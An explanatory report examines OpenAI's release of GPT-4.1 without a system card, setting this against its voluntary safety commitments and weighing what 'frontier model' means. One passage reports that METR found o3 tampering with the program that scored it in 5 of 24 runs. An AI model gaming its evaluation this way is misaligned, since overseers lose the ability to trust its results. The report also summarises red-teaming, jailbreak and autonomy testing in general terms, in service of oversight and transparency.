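# OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card

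## What a system card is and what happened in April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a large language model, on 14 April 2025, together with two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The software developer Willison noted the same day in *GPT-4.1* (2025) that all three were available only through the API, the interface developers use to build a company's models into their own software. OpenAI did not publish a system card for them. A system card is a developer's report on an AI system's safety tests, limitations and safeguards. OpenAI had written one for GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, but said in a single line that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

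The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, included dozens of benchmark scores and no safety results. It also announced that GPT-4.5 would leave the API in three months and recommended GPT-4.1 as a cheaper substitute. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 that covered harmful content, attempts to get around the safeguards, false statements, bias and outside testing, but it released GPT-4.1 without one.

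### What a card contains

OpenAI explained the idea in June 2023, in OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to a US government agency that was collecting views on how to hold AI developers to account. It had published two cards by then, for GPT-4 and for the image generator DALL-E 2. The word "system" matters here. What a model does in the world depends partly on things outside the model, such as who may use it, which filters sit around it and whether anyone watches for abuse, and OpenAI wanted the document to cover those too. (With an API release the developer supplies a good part of the system, so no card can cover all of it.)

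OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, is a typical example. GPT-4o accepts text, images and sound, but the card focuses on its voice.

The GPT-4o system card includes tests for disallowed content. Testers send the model requests that it ought to refuse and count how often it avoids an unsafe answer. They also send harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first test. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech, and it answered about 90% of the harmless requests. Scores this high give a reader little information. In the card for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI (2024) also reported results on a harder set of requests, where GPT-4o scored 71% and o1 scored 92%. A model's score can depend heavily on the test set, so it helps to have a description of the tests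 along with the numbers.

A system card also covers red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. OpenAI gave more than 100 outsiders, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024. Their work informed the numerical tests and the safeguards. During testing, for example, the model in rare cases began imitating the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the red-teamer's. OpenAI then built a classifier that compares the output with a short list of approved voices and ends the conversation if it doesn't match. The card includes the recording, a description of the classifier and its error rates.

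The next tests, for dangerous capabilities, measure what the model could do to help someone who wanted to cause severe harm, whether or not it would normally refuse. OpenAI ran these under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for such testing. At the time, the policy had four categories and four ratings: low, medium, high and critical.

| Category | Test of GPT-4o | Result | Rating |
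|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking-contest tasks, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of collegiate, 1% of professional | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat, with the internet or with GPT-4o; automated questions on laboratory know-how | 69% on the automated questions | Low |
| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots on political topics, against professional human writing | More persuasive than the human text in 3 of 12 comparisons | Medium, marginally |
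| Model autonomy | Copying itself and acquiring resources without help, 100 trials | 0% | Low |

For the biology test, OpenAI also trained a research-only version of GPT-4o that would answer dangerous questions. Without a step like this, a low score might only mean that the model had declined to answer.

The last element is the decision to deploy. A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category, so GPT-4o counted as medium. The rule in force allowed OpenAI to deploy a model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing one rated high or below. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviewed the test results and recommended the ratings. OpenAI designed most of the tests, set the thresholds and made the decision, but the card lets outsiders see the reasoning and argue with it.

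Full system cards had grown further by the week of the GPT-4.1 release. On 16 April 2025, two days after that release, OpenAI (2025) published one for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. For that card, it had given early access to the US and UK government institutes for AI testing and to three outside evaluators. One of the evaluators, the research nonprofit METR, asked o3 to speed up a piece of code and found that in 5 of 24 runs the model had tampered with the program that scored it. A buyer could not learn about this kind of behavior from a table of benchmark scores.

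### Who uses a card, and for what

Developers choosing a model are the most immediate readers of a system card. Someone who builds a tutoring app on the API writes standing instructions ("don't give away the answer") and needs to know how well the model follows them when a student pushes. When OpenAI tested this case for the o1 card, o1 followed the developer's instruction 92% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. But o1, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4o on another test in the card. OpenAI used the system message, which ranks above the developer's instructions, to ban a certain phrase, then used a developer message to try to trick the model into saying it. o1 kept to the ban 70% of the time and GPT-4o 82%.

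The lack of such figures for GPT-4.1 had practical consequences. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI products, described moving a test chatbot from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The old safety instructions were much less effective on the new model, and his team needed four to five hours to write new ones that worked. CyberScoop expected that a firm without security specialists would reuse its old instructions. With a system card, such a firm might well have known that they needed rewriting.

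Outside researchers use cards as evidence about the company. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index in which Stanford's research center CRFM scores AI developers on openness, draws on the o3 and o4-mini card for its entry on how OpenAI acquires training data. OpenAI scored zero on that item, but even a card that discloses little gives researchers a fixed text to grade.

OpenAI also refers governments to its system cards. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contains OpenAI's answers to an international questionnaire on AI safety practices. OpenAI pointed to the GPT-4o card for details of its red-teaming and said it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". If a company answers official questions by pointing to its cards, a model without a card also leaves a gap in those answers.

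### Testing is one thing, publishing another

A missing card does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests. OpenAI's own documents include examples of it running tests without publishing a card, and of it publishing a card without running the tests.

Tests can happen without publication. The US and UK institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, but the o1 card mentions this in just one sentence, which says the evaluations were "not included in this report". A card can also come out before testing is complete. Red-teaming of the GPT-4o API was still going on when the GPT-4o card was published, and METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, made the assessments in that card after OpenAI had released the model's text version.

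There is little evidence on whether OpenAI safety-tested GPT-4.1 before release. On 14 May 2025, a month after the API release, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini "went through standard safety evaluations". It put the results in a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. The note doesn't date the tests, so OpenAI may have run them all before 14 April or run some of them afterwards. Testing before release seems more likely, because OpenAI uses the same tests internally when it decides on deployment, according to the hub text in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. But because OpenAI published no system card with the release, nobody outside the company could check this in April.

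The hub also covered less than a system card. Its four headings were disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), false statements, and whether a model follows the right instructions when two sets conflict. It had no heading for dangerous-capability tests or outside red-teaming. Its one advantage was that OpenAI meant to update it over time, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explained, whereas a card describes a system at launch.

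A company can also document a release without writing a separate system card. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it wrote that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card. A one-sentence note like this tells developers which results to rely on.

### What "frontier model" can mean

OpenAI's reason depends on what "frontier" means, and the word has several definitions. Loosely, a frontier model is one that is the most capable of its time or close to it. The first difficulty is deciding which models to compare it against.

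When CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a 2023 statement in which the company had spoken of models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That is a demanding standard, because a new model must surpass the best model from any company. A comparison with the developer's own earlier models would be easier to meet for a company that is behind its rivals. Several laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is a fixed number that doesn't change as competitors improve.

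The spokesperson also cited a passage in OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework that sets a different test. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't already address. A model that is middling overall could meet this test because of one skill, while the best model in the world at writing could fall outside it.

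"Most capable" is ambiguous even when comparing one company's models in a single month. GPT-4.1 did better than o1 at fixing real software bugs but worse on graduate-level science questions, so whether it was at OpenAI's frontier depends on the task.

### Dates

- 21 July 2023: OpenAI and six other companies make voluntary pledges on AI safety, security and trust, the White House commitments.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
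- 8 August 2024: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o card, some time after the model's text version went on release.
- 5 December 2024: OpenAI publishes the o1 card.
- 2 February 2025: OpenAI launches Deep Research, a web research tool, ahead of its safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.
- 9 April 2025: Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, report that Google has released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the equivalent document.
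- 14 April 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in the API without a system card.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report the next day.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini with a full card, the first under Version 2.
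- 14 May 2025: GPT-4.1 arrives in ChatGPT, and OpenAI opens the Safety Evaluations Hub.
- 27 August 2025: OpenAI and its rival Anthropic publish tests of each other's models. GPT-4.1 is among them, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires public reports for the models it covers.
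- 12 November 2025: OpenAI covers an update to an existing model with a short supplement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).
- 10 February 2026: Fortune (2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of its safety policy.
- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT and keeps it in the API.
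- October 2026: OpenAI issues an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna, one of several for revised models in its public collection of cards, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*.

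## What OpenAI had promised to publish, 2023 to February 2025

Between June 2023 and February 2025, OpenAI wrote or signed five public texts about safety reports for its AI systems, none of them a contract or a law. Two of the texts apply to every new system OpenAI deploys, and the other three apply only to systems at or beyond the frontier.

### The comment to the NTIA, June 2023

The earliest statement is in a comment that OpenAI sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on 12 June 2023. OpenAI called system cards a key part of its approach to accountability and wrote that it publishes them "for new AI systems that we deploy". Taken literally, this covers models of any size or capability, whether released to developers or in ChatGPT.

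In the same comment, OpenAI supported licensing, but only for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" (models that can do a wide range of tasks after training on a large amount of data). It did not limit what it said about system cards to the most capable models.

Still, the sentence describes a current practice and contains no promise to continue it. The practice was also less extensive than the sentence suggests, since neither of OpenAI's two cards was for the model behind the original ChatGPT. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the comment as OpenAI's policy, but would have had trouble holding the company to it.

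### The White House commitments, July 2023

Less than six weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI made an actual pledge. Together with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft it agreed to eight commitments, which the Biden administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the sixth, the companies promised public reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

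- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limits on the model's performance that affect which uses it is suitable for
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy

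There is no deadline, so a report that comes out months after a release can still satisfy the commitment.

The words "within scope" matter most because, under a scope clause, every commitment that refers to specific models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists examples of models that a new one must surpass: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

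"Current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and most large models released in 2025 would easily exceed it. If it means the date of each release, the threshold rises whenever any company releases a better model, and a developer owes a report only if its new model surpasses every model already released. The second reading fits the word "frontier" better, and companies would have had little reason to promise reports indefinitely on everything stronger than GPT-4. But the named models give the first reading some support, and the dispute over GPT-4.1 depends partly on which reading is correct.

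"Overall" and "significant" are also undefined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. Two people independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 75.6%, and similarly ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreements.

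OpenAI scored highest in that study, at 83.3% against an average of 53%. It met five of the seven indicators on public reporting, missing those for limitations and domains of appropriate use. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's reports were among the better ones up to the end of 2024, when the study's evidence ends. But for indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored only the company's flagship, so their method couldn't detect a missing report on a lesser model.

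The administration changed the scope clause in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The new wording, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced. OpenAI was not one of the eight, and its copy of the pledges, in *Moving AI governance forward*, has the July wording. Neither version would require a report on a new model that is weaker overall than one the same company already sells, unless the comparison is fixed to the models of July 2023.

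The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies commit to reporting publicly on "their AI systems' capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses. It doesn't limit which systems this covers, so someone who read only this summary would have expected more than the companies had promised. The limit was public, though. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organization GovAI, called the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.

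The companies also set no end date for the commitments, intending them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A change of president does not end them under this wording, and the United States had no such federal law in April 2025. The clause does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues.

### Two summits, October 2023 and May 2024

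The UK's technology secretary asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023, and they did so in late October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In its contribution, OpenAI (2023) repeated the sentence from the NTIA comment, including the words "for new AI systems that we deploy", so it was still describing its practice in broad terms three months after accepting the narrow White House scope.

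The UK update is also evidence of how OpenAI read the White House pledge at the time. OpenAI described DALL-E 3, an image generator, as its first major public release of a new model since signing, and treated its red-teaming as covered by the commitments. That fits the clause, which listed DALL-E 2 as the image model a new one had to surpass. OpenAI had also published a card for GPT-4's ability to interpret pictures, though a strict reading probably did not require it, since GPT-4 was itself on the list of models to surpass. Both that card and DALL-E 3's came out before the features reached ChatGPT.

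OpenAI's Aleksander Madry gave US senators a similar account in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. He listed "releasing system cards" among the company's safety work, without limiting this to frontier models, and linked OpenAI's safety efforts to the July 2023 commitments.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other organizations agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

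The Seoul commitments set a lower bar than the White House ones because they also cover a model that only equals the best. But they are limited to general-purpose models. An image generator such as DALL-E 3 can hardly count as one, so the Seoul commitments probably leave out a kind of model that the White House commitments explicitly cover.

The reporting duty is also weaker, because the Seoul text does not require a report for each release or repeat the four required contents. The companies affirmed a list of "current best practices", which includes reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Separately, they promised to be public about how they assess and manage risk, except where the information would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. The main document they promised to publish was a general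 safety framework, due by the following summit in France.

The Seoul commitments added to the older ones. OpenAI (2024) called them "additional" in its statement that day, and a UK government press release mentioned the US commitments among those that already existed. OpenAI's statement also set out ten safety practices the company was using. The first is testing before release, but the list includes no promise to publish system cards. The statement did discuss the red-teaming of GPT-4o, whose system card OpenAI did not publish until August.

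### The Paris update, February 2025

On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". The word "frontier" was new here, and OpenAI did not define it. "Regularly" is weaker than the "all" in the White House text.

In the surrounding passage, OpenAI explained the purpose of the cards in nearly the same words as in 2023, and its description of their contents followed the four items in the White House commitments: safety evaluations, performance limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

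It then listed six cards it had released since signing those commitments. Two from 2023 covered DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's ability to interpret pictures. In 2024 OpenAI released cards for GPT-4o in August, and for o1 and the video generator Sora in December. The latest, from January 2025, covered Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

OpenAI also promised to publish a system card for deep research before expanding access to the tool, which it had launched five days earlier.

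The list shows that OpenAI did not reserve system cards for "frontier" models. It includes image and video generators, which are not frontier models in the Seoul sense, and a card for a new feature of an existing model. But it has no entry for GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) or GPT-4o mini (July 2024), two language models that OpenAI sold through the API. OpenAI seems to have written cards mainly when a release brought a new kind of capability or risk, and to have skipped some cheaper or improved versions of existing models. If so, neither "new AI systems that we deploy" nor "new frontier AI systems" accurately described which releases got cards.

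### How the wording changed

| Date | Text | Systems covered | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI, comment to the NTIA | "new AI systems that we deploy" | Description of practice |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Significant new releases of generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | Pledge, with four required contents |
| October 2023 | OpenAI, UK summit update | "new AI systems that we deploy" | Description of practice |
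| May 2024 | UK government, Seoul commitments | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced | Pledge, without required contents for each report |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, Paris update | "new frontier AI systems", undefined | Description of practice |

The scope narrows in July 2023, widens in October and then narrows again. The texts had different purposes, which explains part of the variation. In the NTIA comment, OpenAI was describing its practices to an agency. The White House commitments needed one rule that seven competing companies would accept, and the Seoul commitments dealt mainly with severe risks from the most capable systems. These differences do not by themselves prove that OpenAI was planning a retreat.

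The fairest comparison is between the UK and Paris updates, because OpenAI wrote both alone as progress reports for a summit, and their passages on system cards share much of the same language. "New AI systems that we deploy" in the UK update became "new frontier AI systems" in the Paris update. OpenAI may have narrowed the wording because the Paris update reported on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, and the Seoul ones apply only to frontier AI. The narrower version was still OpenAI's most recent description of its practice when it released GPT-4.1 two months after the Paris update.

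### Who could enforce the promises

All of these statements were voluntary. Wang and colleagues say a key design flaw of the White House commitments was the lack of any mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. There were no penalties for breaking them. The Seoul signatories promised to hold themselves accountable through internal rules, and no outside body could punish them.

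When the White House announced the AI companies' commitments, VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* took for granted that they were unenforceable. The law firm Kelley Drye disagreed. Its article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even if the promise was voluntary. The FTC had done so many times against firms that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The AI companies had affirmed their commitments in public at the White House, and some, including OpenAI, had posted them on their own websites. Kelley Drye considered the pledge to report capabilities and limitations specific enough to act on, and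 noted that US states have nearly identical powers.

The FTC later took a similar view of privacy promises, warning companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made" (quoted in MediaPost, *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*).

A case over a single missing system card would still be hard to win. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI had misled consumers, and OpenAI had published the scope clause along with the promise. Kelley Drye says that, with loopholes of this sort, the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, not at how a contracts lawyer would read it. That argument would help the FTC more with the fact sheet, which has no scope clause, but the White House wrote it. OpenAI's own broad statements from June and October 2023 also lack a scope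 clause, but OpenAI prepared them for governments, not customers.

Federal policy has since made such a case less likely. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its investigations so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The agency can still act against deceptive claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a July 2026 FTC proposal under which AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed purposes. The proposal concerns accuracy, not missing safety reports.

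### The commitments since January 2025

The US government has neither clearly upheld the 2023 commitments nor formally dropped them since Donald Trump returned to office.

The companies' position was already uncertain before then. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and wrote about US leadership in AI.

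On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this ended a requirement for developers of certain powerful models to report on training and testing. Those reports went to the government, so the order had never required a public system card. The White House commitments predated the order, which Biden signed in October 2023, and did not depend on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the commitments "were not undone" when Trump revoked the order.

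The little evidence from the following weeks is consistent with this. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments by late February 2025. The sources were talking about the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models by agreement with their developers, so they may have meant those agreements and not the 2023 pledges. Either way, the lack of withdrawals doesn't show that the companies were keeping their commitments. The Biden administration had said in 2023 that it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The text of the commitments is now in the online archive of Biden's White House.

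The Trump administration has since made its own voluntary arrangements, which concern government access to models. In May 2026 it announced agreements under which CAISI, a center in the Commerce Department, can evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies can take part in these arrangements without publishing anything. In August, Forlini reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the administration planned to share the details of its vetting process only with a select group of companies.

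## The release and OpenAI's reason for publishing no report

OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a practical model for software developers that was cheaper to run than GPT-4o and better at programming and following instructions. In April it said little about why these improvements did not make GPT-4.1 a frontier model, but the launch announcement contains most of the numbers needed to check whether it was one.

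### What OpenAI released

The biggest change was the amount of text the models accept. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano accept about 1 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI noted that 1 million tokens is more than eight copies of the source code of React, a popular programming library, so a developer could submit a large program or a stack of contracts in one request.

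Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth as much and GPT-4.1 nano a twentieth. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a median query and described nano as its fastest and cheapest model ever.

Most of the announcement is about performance. OpenAI published a table with 28 rows of test results and described the experiences of six companies that had tried the model early. Thomson Reuters, for example, found that its legal assistant reviewed sets of documents 17% more accurately with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o. OpenAI's claim that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" is nearly right for GPT-4.1, which scored higher than GPT-4o in 24 of the 25 rows that have a score for both. The claim is less accurate for GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 5.7% on ComplexFuncBench, a test of whether a model can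 call outside software functions correctly, while GPT-4o mini scored 38.6%.

OpenAI disclosed some weaknesses. In a test called Graphwalks, a model receives a large network of random codes and has to find every code a given number of steps from a starting point. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on inputs below 128,000 tokens and 19.0% on longer ones. Early testers also found that it took instructions more literally than GPT-4o, so OpenAI advised developers to spell out what they wanted. Neither disclosure was about harmful requests or attempts to get around the safeguards.

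### How GPT-4.1 scored against other models

OpenAI's table compares GPT-4.1 with five of the company's older models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot (diff) | Programming exercises, solved by editing files | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
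| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| MultiChallenge | Following instructions over a long conversation | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (128,000 tokens) | Finding the right one of two similar passages in a long text | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, and OpenAI ran both at high effort. GPT-4.1 answers without working through a problem first. This puts it at a disadvantage in mathematics and science, but if the question is what a user can get a model to do, the comparison is still fair.

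OpenAI led with SWE-bench Verified, in which a model receives a codebase and a description of a problem and must write a working fix. It cited GPT-4.1's score in calling it "a leading model for coding". In the text of the announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 by 26.6 points, but the scores in the table differ by only 16.6. The table is almost certainly right, because OpenAI (2025) had also reported 38% for GPT-4.5 in that model's system card. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions would not run on its systems. Counting them all as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%, still the highest in the table.

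However, OpenAI had already reported a higher score. In February 2025, its *Deep research system card* reported 68% for deep research, a model missing from the April table. The supporting software around a model can change its score considerably, so figures from different documents are only roughly comparable. For example, the February card puts deep research 20 points above o1, which implies about 48% for o1, while the April table lists 41.0%. Still, the 13-point gap between deep research and GPT-4.1 is probably too large to come from the setup alone.

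GPT-4.1 looks less impressive on the other tests. Twenty-five of the 28 rows have a score for at least one older model, and GPT-4.1 beat all the older models in only three of them: SWE-bench Verified, the long-text search in the last row above, and a test of reasoning about charts from scientific papers. Even in programming, o1 and o3-mini did better on the Aider exercises, and GPT-4.5 earned $186,000 to GPT-4.1's $176,000 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices.

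OpenAI's table includes no models from other companies. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes this and adds some rivals' results on MultiChallenge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 51.9%, followed by the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 was more than 13 points behind Gemini. It also trailed Google's and Anthropic's models on programming tests, according to Heise's *GPT-4.1 is here*. OpenAI did claim one record among all companies' models, a score of 72.0% on the part of Video-MME in which a model answers questions about 30-to-60-minute videos without subtitles.

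### Four meanings of "frontier"

Whether OpenAI's reason is valid depends on what it meant by "frontier." It did not define the term in April, beyond referring CyberScoop to its 2023 commitments and its new Preparedness Framework.

#### Best overall

If a frontier model is the most capable model overall, OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not one. GPT-4.1 was behind Google's and Anthropic's best models, and behind o1 on most of OpenAI's own tests. That definition is also the most natural reading of the 2023 wording that OpenAI's spokesperson cited, unless the wording means the frontier as of July 2023.

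OpenAI's marketing was less modest. Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"* quotes a description in its headline that is hard to reconcile with o1's scores in science and mathematics. OpenAI's developer documentation later used a narrower label, "Smartest non-reasoning model". That label is also debatable for April 2025, when OpenAI still sold GPT-4.5, another non-reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 in 16 of the 24 rows that include both, though often by a point or less.

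Very few models are "best overall", so that is a poor test for deciding which ones need safety reports. A company could release several models in a row, each slightly weaker than its best one, without having to publish a report on any of them.

#### Best at something

OpenAI's reason is weakest if leading in one important skill is enough to make a model a frontier model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 had the record on understanding long videos, and the model was well ahead of OpenAI's older models at finding the right passage in a long text.

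These skills do not obviously matter for safety. Answering questions about an hour of video seems unlikely to lead to severe harm. Programming is more likely to matter, because OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as evidence when it rated models for autonomy. It raised deep research to medium risk in that category largely because the model scored 68% on the test, while GPT-4.5, which scored 38%, stayed at low. GPT-4.1 scored roughly midway between them. Even a medium rating probably would not have been alarming, since OpenAI could deploy medium-risk models and deep research was already in use. But OpenAI published no rating with the release, so a reader of the launch announcement could not tell whether GPT-4.1 was low or medium.

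#### Most training compute

By this measure OpenAI was probably right, but nobody outside the company can check. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training methods.

GPT-4.1 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens when it came out, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in a newsletter about AI models. Those prices are about 38 and 19 times those of GPT-4.1. A price reflects the cost of running a model (and what customers will pay) more than the cost of training it, and a company can train a small model for a long time. But OpenAI also described GPT-4.5 as "a large, compute-intensive model" and GPT-4.1 as the cheaper alternative.

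Training compute had also become a poor guide to ability by then. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Yet Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed the much larger GPT-4.5 in early users' benchmark results.

#### New kinds of use

A model can also be new in what people can do with it, and by this measure OpenAI has a fairly good case for not publishing a report. GPT-4.1 takes text and images and produces text, as GPT-4o already did, and it cannot handle sound. Many of OpenAI's earlier system cards were for products that did add new capabilities, such as voice, video or control of a web browser.

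The best counterexample is the 1-million-token input limit. Developers could now give the model an entire program, where GPT-4o could take only parts of it. OpenAI said that better instruction following and better use of long inputs made the models "considerably more effective at powering agents", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The investment firm Carlyle, an early tester, found that GPT-4.1 was the first model to overcome certain failures with long documents, including overlooking material in the middle. But developers were already building agents on GPT-4o, so this is an existing use on a larger scale.

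### The comparison with GPT-4.5

OpenAI's reason is harder to reconcile with its handling of GPT-4.5. That model came out on 27 February 2025, less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1, and had a full system card. In the first version of that card, the chapter on dangerous capabilities opens with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model".

OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model but brought no new frontier capabilities beyond those of its earlier reasoning models, and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the dangerous-capability tests. This is roughly the "best overall" meaning, and it fits GPT-4.1 just as well.

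OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours, "for reasons unclear", Kahn reported, and Interconnects also noted that it was missing from the updated card. Interconnects argued that the original claim was wrong because GPT-4.5 was the largest model ever available to the public, and estimated that training it took about ten times as much computing power as training GPT-4.

There are at least two ways to read the deletion, and both cause problems for OpenAI's later reason:

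- OpenAI still believed the sentence but did not want it in the card, perhaps because it was awkward publicity for an expensive new product. Then OpenAI had knowingly written a full card for a model it did not consider frontier, and "not a frontier model" cannot by itself explain why GPT-4.1 had none.
- OpenAI decided that the sentence was wrong and that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model after all. Then it has to explain why GPT-4.1 was not one, having told developers that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" and could replace GPT-4.5.

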